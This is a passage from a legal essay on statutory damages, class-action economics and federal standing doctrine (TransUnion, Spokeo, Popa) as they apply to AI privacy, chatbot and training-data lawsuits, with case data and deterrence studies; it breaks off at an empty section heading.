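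Plaintiffs have continued to get past this first stage in 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a ruling that plaintiffs could pursue an eavesdropping claim by alleging that an outside company used AI to analyse callers' words and mood without disclosure. In August a California judge ruled on claims against Otter.ai, whose assistant transcribes online meetings. *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge allowed claims over interception, eavesdropping and voice biometrics, but dismissed the claim of unauthorised computer access and some plaintiffs' claims to an expectation of privacy.

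Federal wiretap law can exempt an AI developer that could be liable in California. In Lisota v. Heartland Dental, patients' calls to dental clinics went through an AI phone service from RingCentral. An Illinois federal judge dismissed the case in January 2026 because the law exempts what a phone provider does in the ordinary course of its business. According to Covington (2026), the judge considered analysing calls part of the service, and using them to refine the AI at least incidental to it. Under California's capability test, a vendor can count as a third party merely because it is able to use calls to refine its AI. The same product could therefore expose its developer to $5,000 in damages for a call from Los Angeles and nothing under federal law for a call from Chicago.

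These rulings decided only whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue, and none awarded damages. Some cases stay at that stage for a long time. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) shows that Google was still trying to have claims over its call-centre AI dismissed in August 2026.

A case about ordinary tracking software gives a better idea of the possible damages. In 2025 a jury found that Meta had violated the privacy of people who used Flo, a period-tracking app. Their lawyers told the judge that CIPA required $5,000 for each class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). At that rate, Meta would owe $8 billion to the 1.6 million possible claimants mentioned in Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). Settlements in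 the same litigation total $59.5 million, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Labaton Keller Sucharow. Divided among 1.6 million people, that would be about $37 each.

A similar suit, filed against OpenAI in May 2026, alleges that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' questions to Meta and Google. The Deep Dive's *Class Action Accuses OpenAI of Routing ChatGPT Queries to Meta and Google* reports that the plaintiff, Amargo Couture, wants $5,000 per violation under CIPA. She also wants $10,000, or $100 a day, under federal law, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. A million Californians with one violation each would have claims worth $5 billion under CIPA alone.

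As with BIPA, the threat should work well when prevention is cheap. A restaurant can play a short message saying that an outside company's AI is on the line, and a vendor can give up the right and the technical ability to reuse calls. A vendor whose software handles a million calls from Californians faces nominal liability of $5 billion, so even a 0.1 percent chance of paying in full would justify spending $5 million on such measures.

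### Newer AI laws and the children's data case

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates chatbots designed to keep people company. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind that user at least every three hours to take a break.

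Someone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is larger, plus legal fees. The law requires an "injury in fact", so a user who simply did not get a reminder may have no claim. Under BIPA, by contrast, Stacy Rosenbach needed no injury beyond the violation itself.

SB 243 shares BIPA's original weakness because its fixed damages are per violation. If a chatbot failed to give a teenager one required reminder a day for a year, and a court counted each failure separately, a teenager who could show an injury would have a claim worth $365,000. Illinois eventually limited each person to one recovery, but SB 243 has no such limit. The California law is less than a year old, so courts have had little time to interpret it or award damages.

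Other fixed sums apply to AI imitations of people. Since 2025, California has let the heirs of a dead performer claim at least $10,000 from anyone who uses an unauthorised digital replica of the performer in a film or recording. The federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets people claim $500 for an illegal robocall, and up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under this law, though courts no longer have to follow its interpretation. Robocalls are the closer example of small, widespread harm, since an AI caller can annoy millions of people for a few seconds each.

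Some large privacy suits do not rely on a fixed sum. On October 13, 2026, for example, a mother sued OpenAI on behalf of her two children and everyone else in the country who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then used it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the suit among 13 complaints filed against the company in two days.

*OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs ask for restitution, OpenAI's profits from the data, punitive damages, and a stake in the company or its cash value. The plaintiffs compare OpenAI to a thief who turns stolen grapes into wine and should pay for the wine. They also argue that California law makes OpenAI's terms void for minors. If they are right, the arbitration clause is void too, which removes an obstacle to a class action.

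Asking for a share of the gains avoids pricing each child's privacy, but a court would have to decide how much of OpenAI's value came from children's data. The complaint values the company at more than $1 trillion. If a court attributed a thousandth of that to the children's data, they would receive $1 billion, and if it attributed a millionth, $1 million. The complaint suggests dividing the money according to how much text and other data each child supplied, but this doesn't determine the total.

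### How large the sum should be

If a statute gave each of the assistant's 50 million users $1,000, the developer's nominal liability would be $50 billion for a $200 million harm. With *q* at 0.25, damages under the *h/q* rule would be only $16 each, or $800 million in total. At $1,000 each, the developer would expect to pay $12.5 billion and might therefore withdraw a useful product.

A legislature is unlikely to arrive at $16. It would have to know how much a typical victim loses and how often companies pay, usually before the harm has happened and often for injuries that have no market price. A round figure is easier to agree on and to explain to voters.

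Legislators may also intend fixed damages to help people who sue alone. When Congress debated the robocall law in 1991, its sponsor, Senator Fritz Hollings, hoped people could sue in small claims court without a lawyer. The actual loss from one unwanted call would not justify an afternoon there, but $500 might.

In a class action, the amount needed to make a suit worthwhile falls as the class grows. In the running example, the case costs $5 million to bring, and the lawyer has a 25 percent chance of winning and takes 25 percent of the award. With *N* class members and damages of *d* each, the lawyer breaks even when

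*0.25 × 0.25 × N × d = $5 million*,

or when *d* is $80 million divided by *N*. A class of 10,000 people needs $8,000 each to attract a lawyer. A class of one million needs $80 each, and a class of 50 million needs $1.60. Once a class has more than five million members, the $16 required for deterrence is more than enough to pay for the case. A single sum written into a statute cannot suit both the class of 10,000 and the class of 50 million.

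Congress ran into this problem with the Truth in Lending Act, which gave borrowers at least $100 if a lender failed to disclose the terms of credit properly. In Ratner v. Chemical Bank (1972), a cardholder wanted to sue on behalf of about 130,000 people, and a win would have cost the bank at least $13 million for a technical violation. The judge refused to allow a class action. Congress then removed the $100 minimum for classes and capped their total recovery. The cap is now $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

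A cap like this protects companies from ruin, but it would badly weaken deterrence of diffuse harm. If the assistant's developer could never owe more than $1 million in damages, it would not spend $30 million on prevention or care whether the flaw affected 500,000 users or 50 million. A cap set at a multiple of the total harm would avoid this, but someone would have to prove the total harm, and fixed damages exist partly to make that unnecessary.

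Another remedy is to let the court choose the amount. Copyright law does this by setting a wide range, and the Illinois Supreme Court interpreted BIPA as leaving the amount to the trial judge. Discretion lets a court award $1,000 to a lone plaintiff and $16 to each member of a huge class. The drawback is that a developer deciding whether to spend $30 million won't learn which figure the judge will choose until years later.

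A legislature could instead set an award per person that falls as the class grows. A statute might award $1,000 for each of the first 10,000 people and $16 for every person after that, with the class sharing the total equally. One person suing alone would get $1,000. A class of 50 million would get about $810 million, close to the ideal $800 million, and the developer could calculate this total in advance. But a class of 10,000 would receive $10 million for losses of $40,000, so developers would still pay too much for small flaws.

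Making the losing company pay the plaintiffs' lawyers separately would reduce that problem, because the damages would no longer have to cover the cost of the suit. The fee would have to exceed the lawyers' normal rates, since they earn nothing from cases they lose. A lawyer who wins one case in four needs four times the normal fee to break even. In Bartz, where the fee came out of the settlement, Martínez-Olguín awarded 3.75 times the lawyers' hourly bill.

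### When damages become unconstitutional

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process loosely limits statutory damages. The leading case is St. Louis, Iron Mountain and Southern Railway v. Williams (1919). Arkansas allowed passengers to recover between $50 and $300 from a railway that charged more than the legal fare. A passenger who had overpaid by 66 cents won $75, about 114 times her loss.

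The Supreme Court upheld the award. It said that a penalty violates due process only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable", and that lawmakers could consider the public interest and a railway's countless opportunities to overcharge people, as well as the passenger's loss. This is close to the reasoning behind *h/q*. If fewer than one overcharged passenger in 114 ever made the railway pay, $75 was not too much for deterrence.

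Williams was about one passenger's award. In Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered the total owed for many violations. A jury had found that ViSalus, which sold weight-loss products, made 1,850,440 illegal robocalls. At $500 per call, the company owed $925 million. The court held that a total can be unconstitutional even when the amount per call is not, though only in extreme cases, and told the trial judge to reconsider the award.

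In an earlier case, Golan v. FreeEats.com (2019), a company faced $1.6 billion in fixed damages for about 3.2 million robocalls promoting a film. The trial judge cut this to $32 million, or $10 a call, and the Eighth Circuit upheld the reduction. The $10 figure is of the same order of magnitude as the $16 in the running example, but the judge reached it by asking what was reasonable rather than by estimating *q*.

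The Seventh Circuit was less sympathetic in 2020, when the satellite television company Dish Network challenged a $280 million award over telemarketing calls. It reasoned that a company cannot complain about an enormous total that results only from its breaking the law millions of times. This is the better rule for diffuse harm as long as the damages per person are sensible, since 50 million losses of $4 are 50 million times worse than one. When the damages per person are hundreds of times the loss, multiplying them by 50 million magnifies the excess, and the Ninth Circuit's approach lets courts correct it.

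In California a company can raise this objection only late in the case. Under Bateman, judges can't consider the size of the damages at certification, though under ViSalus they can reduce them after a verdict. Very few class actions reach a verdict, so the limit matters mostly in settlement talks. In Bartz, some authors objected that $3,000 was too little when the law allowed $150,000. Martínez-Olguín rejected the objection partly because courts have seen a potential due process problem in very large statutory awards to a class. The Capitol Forum's *Anthropic Facing Massive Potential Damages in Newly Certified Copyright Class Action* had also noted that damages could technically exceed $1 trillion but that due process would almost certainly prevent it.

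Settling for a fraction of a large fixed sum does not bring the payment into line with the harm. Defenders of these sums can reply that nobody pays them in full. Facebook paid 9 percent of the lowest BIPA figure, and Anthropic paid 2 percent of the copyright maximum. But at Facebook's average of $94 per person, the assistant's developer would pay $4.7 billion for a $200 million harm. Even with only a one in four chance of such a settlement, its expected payment would be almost $1.2 billion, about six times the harm.

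The size of the discount also depends on things that have little to do with the harm, such as how much cash the company has and how much risk its directors will accept. A start-up and a large company whose products have the same flaw and the same number of users could settle for very different amounts.

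## Who may sue in federal court after TransUnion

Plaintiffs seeking statutory damages do not have to prove how much they lost, but they still need standing to sue in federal court. The assistant's users would have standing because they each lost $4. Someone whose voice an AI company recorded without permission may not have standing, however large the statutory damages are.

### Spokeo and TransUnion

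Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "Cases" and "Controversies". The Supreme Court reads these words as requiring plaintiffs to have standing. Standing requires an injury that is particularized, meaning it affects the plaintiff personally, and concrete, meaning it really exists.

In Spokeo v. Robins (2016), a man sued a people-search website because its profile of him was wrong. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers claim $100 to $1,000 from a company that wilfully breaks its rules. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because Spokeo had allegedly violated his own rights and not just other people's. The Supreme Court held that this made his injury particularized but not necessarily concrete. It said a company can violate somebody's statutory rights without causing a concrete injury, and that judges should consider both history and the views of Congress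 when deciding whether an injury is concrete. The Ninth Circuit reconsidered the case and again let him sue.

Five years later the Court applied this rule to a whole class. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold businesses an alert that flagged customers whose names matched names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The alert compared only first and last names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, the dealer's credit check flagged him and a salesman refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car.

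Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts and won about $40 million after an appeal. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors during the seven months the class covered, but nobody had shown that it did so for the other 6,332.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a majority of five that only the 1,853 could sue over the false alerts. He explained that an injury is concrete if it has a "close relationship" to a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised. Physical and monetary harm qualify, as do some intangible harms, such as damage to reputation, disclosure of private information, and intrusion upon seclusion (prying into somebody's private life).

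The harm does not have to match a traditional tort exactly. TransUnion argued that its reports were not strictly false because they called people only a "potential match", but Kavanaugh thought the harm was close enough to that of defamation. He compared the other 6,332 alerts, which had stayed in TransUnion's files, to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, which harms nobody.

Those 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion might have sent their alerts at any time. Kavanaugh answered that a serious risk can justify a court order to prevent harm, but a risk that never materialises does not by itself justify damages. For example, a woman who gets home safely ahead of a reckless driver has no claim against him. Kavanaugh added that there was no evidence these class members knew about the alerts, so many would first learn of their "injury" when a check arrived.

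At the same award per person, the ruling would cut TransUnion's bill from $40 million to about $9 million. This need not weaken deterrence, because in Shavell's formula a company that pays in full for every accident takes the right amount of care without also paying for near misses. But people seldom know who has seen their credit file, so some whose alerts reached a lender will never sue. Paying all 8,185 people would have made up for some of those missing claims. The plaintiffs argued that many of the 6,332 reports had probably gone to businesses outside the seven-month period. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but found the evidence too weak.

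### Whether Congress can decide what counts as harm

Kavanaugh's main reason was the separation of powers. If Congress could let unharmed people sue, he wrote, it could give every American $100 whenever any business broke a pollution law anywhere in the country. Private plaintiffs and their lawyers, who are not accountable to voters, would then decide how aggressively to enforce the law. He thought that choice belonged to the executive branch. His objection applies to private suits used purely for deterrence, even if they deter effectively.

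Justice Thomas, joined by the Court's three liberals, replied that the majority had the history wrong. Courts once required proof of damage only when someone sued over a duty owed to the whole community. When someone sued over a private right, as in a trespass on their land, proving the violation was enough. Congress created such rights too. A 1790 law, for example, let copyright owners recover fixed damages without showing any monetary loss. Thomas also pointed out that TransUnion had sent nearly a quarter of the class's false alerts in just seven months.

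Kagan, in a separate dissent, asked why it was "so speculative" that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. She accepted that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury, but would overrule Congress only if it could not reasonably have thought that a suit would help compensate or prevent harm. Her approach leaves more room for deterrence but still gives judges a reason to reject the $100 pollution claims of people who live nowhere near the pollution.

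Privacy scholars have criticised both the result and the "close relationship" test. Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, call it a "horseshoe test" because being close counts but nobody knows how close is enough. They also question how traditional its benchmarks are, since the privacy torts grew out of an 1890 law review article and courts took decades to accept them. Intrusion upon seclusion has never required disclosure to others, so they see no reason to require it for credit files. A person who knows about a false alert may not apply for a loan or a job, and there is no record of that loss.

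Hua cites a related argument from *Privacy Harms* (2021), a longer article by the same scholars, Citron and Solove. Some privacy violations have small effects on a great many people, but judges look for a serious, immediate injury to one person, preferably physical or financial. Citron and Solove would drop the harm requirement where it is irrelevant to the lawsuit's purpose.

A small harm can still support standing, and courts usually treat even an unwanted robocall as a concrete injury. Standing is harder to establish when the harm is both small and of an unfamiliar kind.

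### Federal privacy cases before and after the ruling

Hua examined whether TransUnion made it harder to bring privacy claims under a statute. Her two searches of the legal database Westlaw, for federal decisions from 2018 to 2024 that discussed privacy, standing and a statutory violation, returned 824 opinions and orders. She excluded those that did not concern data privacy, had no statutory claim, or had not survived an appeal. She read the remaining 579 and recorded the court, the statute, the traditional harm discussed and whether the judge found a concrete injury. She counted a case as a success if at least some of the claims or plaintiffs met the concrete-injury requirement.

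Judges found a concrete injury in 63.4 percent of cases before TransUnion and 56.9 percent afterwards. The rate fell to 47 percent in 2022, then recovered to 56 percent in 2023 and 63 percent in 2024. Hua suggests that courts were strict at first and that plaintiffs then learned to write better complaints.

The results differ greatly by statute:

| Law | Concrete injury found before TransUnion | After TransUnion |
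|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | 23 of 32 (72%) | 24 of 98 (24%) |
| Credit reporting | 29 of 62 (47%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Robocalls | 44 of 56 (79%) | 33 of 37 (89%) |
| California wiretapping (CIPA) | 8 of 9 (89%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |
| Illinois biometrics (BIPA) | 13 of 22 (59%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Video viewing records | 1 of 1 | 10 of 10 |
| All cases | 142 of 224 (63%) | 202 of 355 (57%) |
| All cases except debt collection | 119 of 192 (62%) | 178 of 257 (69%) |

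Debt collection cases account for the whole decline. They tripled while their success rate fell by two-thirds, and without them the overall rate rises from about 62 to about 69 percent. In many of these cases, the debtor complained that a collector had passed personal details to another company, such as a firm that prints letters. After TransUnion, plaintiffs who compared their injury to the public disclosure of private facts succeeded in only 1 of 42 cases. This was because there was usually no sign that the public, or even one identifiable outsider, had seen the details.

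In debt-collection cases, plaintiffs who relied on intrusion upon seclusion succeeded in 14 of 28. In one, a single letter was enough because the debtor had asked the collector to use email. Hua sensibly concludes that plaintiffs should choose their historical comparison carefully, but the choice also depends on the facts, since an unwanted letter bothers its recipient in a way that a transfer of data between two companies does not.

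Debt-collection cases also explain much of the variation between the regional federal appeals courts (circuits). In the Second Circuit, which covers New York, judges found a concrete injury in all 7 cases before TransUnion and in 15 of 36 afterwards. But 17 of those 36 were debt-collection cases, and judges found a concrete injury in only one of them. The share of cases with a concrete injury fell from 65 to 42 percent in the Third Circuit and from 56 to 40 percent in the Seventh, but both declines disappear when debt-collection cases are excluded. The Fourth Circuit's fall from 73 to 42 percent is harder to explain this way. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, the share rose from 58 to 72 percent.

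A circuit's formal test for standing does not predict its results well. The Eleventh Circuit requires an injury to match every element of a traditional tort, while the Third Circuit compares only the general kind of harm. Yet the rate of finding standing in the Eleventh Circuit rose from 53 to 62 percent.

These figures do not show that TransUnion helped or hurt privacy plaintiffs overall. If the ruling had no effect, chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the overall fall about one time in eight, and one at least as large as the rise that appears when debt collection cases are excluded about one time in nine. Excluding those cases also removes some other claims, because a case can include claims under several statutes. Above all, plaintiffs choose which cases to bring. If lawyers stopped filing weak claims in federal court after 2021, the success rate could stay the same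 even though far fewer victims could sue.

Some clear violations do not give people standing to sue in federal court. South Carolina bars companies from making people enter six or more digits of their Social Security number to use a website unless the site also requires another safeguard, such as a password. After a data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, one of its subsidiaries made people enter the digits without such a safeguard to check whether the breach had affected them. The Fourth Circuit held in 2023 that the violation caused no concrete injury.

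### Web tracking, chat logs and false answers

*Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* is a leading case on software that tracks users. Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law after browsing a pet-supplies website that used a Microsoft tool to record visitors' clicks, mouse movements and typing. Judge Jed Rakoff, sitting with the Ninth Circuit, held that she had no concrete injury (Rakoff, 2025). He wrote that the tool had at most collected her street name and her preferences in pet products, much as a shop assistant might notice which aisles attract customers. He added that the common law contained "no free-roaming privacy right", only four separate torts that covered specific harms.

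The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses “Session Replay” Lawsuit*, criticises the comparison with a shop because an assistant is unlikely to record a customer's conversations. But the Third Circuit reached a similar result the same month, refusing to revive a suit against the retailer GameStop over the same tool, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Prevails In Privacy Battle Over 'Session Replay'*. Dempsey, in *Ninth Circuit takes cautious approach to privacy and data security standing*, thinks the Ninth Circuit has become slightly stricter than some others. Hua's data end in 2024, so her 72 percent figure may overstate plaintiffs' chances there today.

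Popa does not rule out claims over chatbot logs. Rakoff accepted that tracking could be offensive if it captured sensitive medical or financial information, and people tell chatbots far more than they reveal on a pet shop's website. A user whose questions about a cancer diagnosis reached an advertising company would have a strong argument, while one who had asked for a pasta recipe would be in much the same position as Popa.

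Even before Popa, federal judges in California disagreed about where to draw this line. In 2023 one dismissed a wiretapping claim against the airline JetBlue because the data concerned only flight prices. Another let a claim against Disney proceed because the company had allegedly linked people's searches and page views to their identities.

AI developers may also argue that no human read the data. Kavanaugh noted in a footnote that defamation generally requires evidence that someone read a document, not merely processed it. A vendor whose software transcribes and scores calls without any employee listening could say that nobody learned what the callers said. This argument is weaker against a claim of intrusion, which depends on the prying itself, regardless of who hears about it afterwards.

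People can more easily sue in federal court over voiceprints and face scans than over records of their clicks. In Bryant v. Compass Group (2020), a case about vending machines that used fingerprints, the Seventh Circuit held that collecting biometric data without informed consent causes a concrete injury. It held that failing to publish a schedule for deleting the data does not, because a company owes that duty to the public in general. If an AI assistant makes a voiceprint of a meeting guest without consent, the guest can therefore usually sue in federal court, though perhaps not over every violation.

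False answers about people are the AI harm most like the one in TransUnion. Suppose a chatbot would wrongly describe 10,000 people as convicted criminals if anyone asked. If employers and neighbours ask about 300 of them, those 300 have suffered an injury much like defamation. The other 9,700 resemble the people whose alerts stayed in TransUnion's files. Someone who discovers the error by asking about themselves has not shown that the chatbot told anyone else, and other people's conversations are normally private. Kagan's reply to the majority also applies here, because chatbots are made to answer questions.

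Laws that require companies to disclose information raise a similar problem. A job applicant sued in Washington State over an advertisement that left out the salary, which state law requires employers to include. In 2024 the federal judge found no clear historical equivalent for a failure to provide information, and no sign that the applicant had wasted time because of it. If a statute required chatbots to identify themselves, a lawsuit by a user who was never fooled could face the same objection. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action* warns that lawsuits to enforce proposed rights to see one's own data may also fail, because those rights resemble the right to a complete credit file.

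Hua advises legislators to tie each right to a traditional harm. California's Consumer Privacy Act does this by allowing private suits only when personal information has been exposed through unauthorised access, theft or disclosure. Hua found 12 cases after TransUnion, and plaintiffs established a concrete injury in 11 of them. The drawback is that nobody can sue until the data have leaked.

### Training data

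Ordinary copyright claims, such as those in Bartz, rarely raise a standing problem because copying interferes with the owner's property. News publishers have had more trouble establishing standing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing an author's name, a title or a copyright notice to conceal infringement. Raw Story and another news organisation alleged that OpenAI had removed these details from their articles before using the articles to train ChatGPT.

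Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit in November 2024 because she found no concrete harm, according to Debevoise's *Journalists’ Lack of Harm Fatal to DMCA Claims Against AI Developer* (2024). The publishers had also asked for an order to prevent future harm, alleging a "substantial likelihood" that ChatGPT would reproduce their work (*Raw Story Order*, 2024). McMahon thought this unlikely for any particular article, given how much text the model had learned from. She also thought the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their work without paying, which this part of the law does not cover.

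Two other judges in the same New York court disagreed. Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) reports that one accepted a similar claim by The Intercept, because removing an author's details resembles a traditional copyright injury even if nobody has yet seen a copy. That judge, Rakoff, later wrote the opinion in Popa. The other judge then ruled for The New York Times on the same point.

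Under McMahon's approach, a publisher needs evidence that the model has reproduced its articles, or is likely to, in order to sue. Under Rakoff's, the developer could be liable for every article it stripped and copied, which gives it a stronger reason to change how it prepares training data.

Raw Story appealed to the Second Circuit. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Raw Story asked the court to decide whether its injury was close enough to one that courts have traditionally recognized and, if not, whether it could demand evidence about where OpenAI had spread its articles. The court scheduled argument for March 18, 2026.

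### Classes that include uninjured people

Kavanaugh wrote that every class member must have standing to recover damages, but left open whether members must show standing before a judge certifies the class. Appeals courts had already disagreed on this. The Ninth Circuit allows a class to include more than a trivial number of uninjured people if the shared questions still outweigh the individual ones. The First and District of Columbia Circuits have rejected classes in which roughly a tenth of the members were uninjured.

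The Supreme Court took up this disagreement in Labcorp v. Davis. Blind patients had sued the laboratory company over check-in kiosks they could not use without help. California law allowed damages of at least $4,000 per violation, and Labcorp objected that the class included people who had never wanted to use a kiosk. The Court heard argument in April 2025 but dismissed the case in June without deciding the question. Only Justice Kavanaugh dissented, and he would have ruled out damages classes that include uninjured members.

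Lower courts have kept ruling without an answer. In July 2026 a federal judge in California refused to certify a class in Lewis v. Magnite, a wiretapping case against an advertising-technology company. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the judge relied on Popa, reasoning that if injury depends on what the software collected about each person, the court would have to examine each person separately. The firm believes this is one of the first rulings to use Popa against a whole class.

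This could protect AI developers more than Popa itself does. Suppose a developer passes the chats of 2 million Californians to an outside company, and one chat in five contains something sensitive. At $5,000 per person, excluding users whose chats weren't sensitive would cut the potential damages from $10 billion to $2 billion, which is still enough to make the developer careful. But if a judge refuses to certify the class because someone would have to read 2 million chats, the 400,000 injured users must sue individually. Each would have to spend $10,000 to pursue a $5,000 claim, so *q* falls close to zero. Software that sorts the chats by sensitivity might make certification possible, if the court trusts it.

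Uninjured class members are also an obstacle to proportional damages. In the earlier example of a biased investment chatbot, only 1,000 of the 5,000 customers were injured and nobody knows which ones, so a federal court could not order payment to all of them. Customers have a better argument against the shop whose filter refused refunds more often to one ethnic group. The shop used the biased filter on all of them, and Kavanaugh's opinion mentions discriminatory treatment as an injury that Congress may let people sue over.

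Federal courts must check standing even when a company agrees to settle a class action. Google offered $8.5 million, less than 7 cents for each of about 129 million people, to end a case about passing users' search terms to other websites. In Frank v. Gaos (2019), the Supreme Court sent the settlement back because the lower courts had not properly checked whether anyone had standing.

### Going to state court instead

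Article III binds only federal courts, so state courts can hear cases that a federal court would have to dismiss, including most claims under federal statutes. Justice Thomas warned in his dissent that TransUnion might have won "a pyrrhic victory", because consumers could bring the same class actions in state courts and the company could not move them to federal court.

Companies usually prefer federal court, and a 2005 law lets them transfer, or "remove", most class actions worth more than $5 million. But the side that wants federal court has to show that the plaintiffs have standing. If a company removes a case and then denies that anyone was injured, the judge will normally send it back to state court. Hua describes the resulting role reversal, in which plaintiffs had to insist that they had no concrete injury while the companies they were suing insisted that they did.

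Illinois residents sued Clearview AI in state court for profiting from their face data, and Clearview moved the case to federal court. The plaintiffs had deliberately limited their class to people with no injury beyond the violation of BIPA itself. In 2021, over Clearview's objection, the Seventh Circuit therefore sent the case back to state court, where Rosenbach allows such claims.

Not everyone can sue in state court instead. Only federal courts can hear copyright cases, so publishers like Raw Story cannot take their claims to a state court. A state court may also lack power over an out-of-state company's dealings with people who live elsewhere, which gives lawyers for a nationwide class a reason to sue in the developer's home state.

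Some states have a similar standing rule. Texas courts largely follow the federal test. Ohio courts do too, with an exception for some cases of public importance. In California, a job applicant named Ernesto Limon sued the Circle K chain under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over the form it used to authorise a background check. A federal court dismissed his case for lack of standing, so he refiled it in state court. A state appeals court ruled in 2022 that he needed a concrete injury there too.

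The Illinois Supreme Court took a similar view in 2025 when a customer sued the pharmacy chain Walgreens under federal law because her receipt showed too many digits of her payment card. BIPA claims are safer in Illinois because that statute itself gives "any person aggrieved" the right to sue. North Carolina's highest court held in 2021 that the state's constitution does not require an injury in fact when a statute gives the plaintiff a right to sue.

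## Evidence that the threat of suits changes what companies do

The best evidence that the threat of lawsuits deters companies comes from cases where a company changes what it does before any court orders it to, while similar companies that face no such threat do not. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the company was responding to lawsuits, bad publicity or new regulation.

Fitzpatrick (2022), in *Do Class Actions Deter Wrongdoing?*, distinguishes specific deterrence, the effect of a suit on the company that faces it, from general deterrence, the effect on companies that nobody has sued yet. He thinks there is little doubt about specific deterrence. Almost a quarter of the federal class settlements he collected over two years required the defendant to change its behaviour, and in some kinds of case the share was as high as 75 percent. For example, several banks agreed to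 stop reordering customers' debit card purchases to collect as many overdraft fees as possible.

Critics reply that many of these promises are cosmetic. Fitzpatrick accepts this for suits over company mergers, but found few examples elsewhere.

General deterrence matters more for the assistant's developer, which has to decide whether to spend $30 million before anyone has sued.

### What Fortune 500 companies reported

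For *A View from Within the Fortune 500*, the law professor Linda Simard sent a questionnaire about class actions over negative-value claims to the chief lawyer of every company on the 2011 Fortune 500 list. Lawyers from 49 companies in 31 industries replied, and 13 of those companies had never faced such a suit.

She sorted the suits into three generations. A first-generation suit uses a new legal theory or unproven facts. A second-generation suit repeats arguments that courts have heard but not settled, and a third-generation suit has well-developed law and evidence behind it. She then tested three hypotheses:

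1. Companies can foresee liability more easily when earlier litigation has developed the issues.
2. A company that has been liable for something will change its conduct and avoid similar suits.
3. A company that learns about suits against its competitors, and uses what it learns, will also avoid similar suits.

Her data supported only the first.

| | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
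|---|---|---|---|
| Rated their ability to foresee the claims as high | 10% | 31% | 75% |
| Rated their ability to estimate the plaintiffs' chances as high | 20% | 34.5% | 75% |
| Rated their ability to estimate the size of the liability as high | 20% | 41% | 75% |
| Had faced such a suit: companies that used good information about competitors | 37.5% | 56% | 53% |
| Had faced such a suit: all other companies | 34% | 59% | 47% |

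Of 25 companies that had faced third-generation suits, 21 (84 percent) reported that they had already faced an earlier generation of a similar dispute. Simard writes that this contradicts deterrence theory.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the question went only to companies facing later suits. Suppose 100 companies each face a first suit, which leads 79 to reform and avoid further suits, while the other 21 don't change and are sued again. If four companies that had never been sued also face later suits, 21 of the 25 later defendants, or 84 percent, are repeat defendants, even though the first suit led 79 percent of companies to reform.

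Simard herself offers other explanations. Both suits may have been about the same past conduct, or the company may have been too slow to change. Lawyers may also have sued companies that had already changed, hoping for a settlement. And if prevention cost more than litigation, a company would rationally choose to be sued.

The test of the third hypothesis compares the 16 companies that had and used good information about their competitors' lawsuits with the 33 that did not. The differences are small, but with so few companies in the first group, the margin of error is 24 percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect. Companies in industries that attract many suits also have more reason to follow their competitors' suits, which would hide any benefit of doing so.

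Fitzpatrick uses the same survey to argue that companies can anticipate class actions. He writes that even for novel theories, they can do so 25 percent of the time. But that figure is the share of responding companies, five of 20, that rated their ability to anticipate such suits as moderate or high. Three of those five gave themselves 4 out of 10, and these self-ratings are weak evidence of how many suits the companies foresaw.

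The first hypothesis is the most relevant to AI, because many suits against developers are first-generation. Three-quarters of the companies rated their ability to foresee such claims as low, and Simard thinks companies are more likely to underestimate their liability than overestimate it. If so, an AI developer will probably take too little care until courts have decided a few cases like its own.

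### Two experiments with opposite results

Simard also describes two experiments on whether the threat of damages changes behavior. In one, Jonathan Cardi and two colleagues asked more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do risky things, such as using a phone while driving. Telling students that they might have to pay damages had little or no effect on their answers, but the threat of criminal punishment did change them.

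Theodore Eisenberg and Christoph Engel instead had people play a 30-round game. In each round, players received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund paid each player 0.4 tokens, so keeping a token gained a player 0.6 and cost each of the others 0.4. One randomly chosen player could then collect damages from anyone who had contributed less.

When that player could recover only their own loss, someone who held back a token still gained a net 0.2, and contributions declined over time. When the player could recover the whole group's loss, contributions stayed higher and nearly stable. This is roughly the difference between an individual suit and a class action. But the players learned within minutes how much they would lose by holding back, whereas a company may wait years to find out.

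### Bread prices and company disclosures

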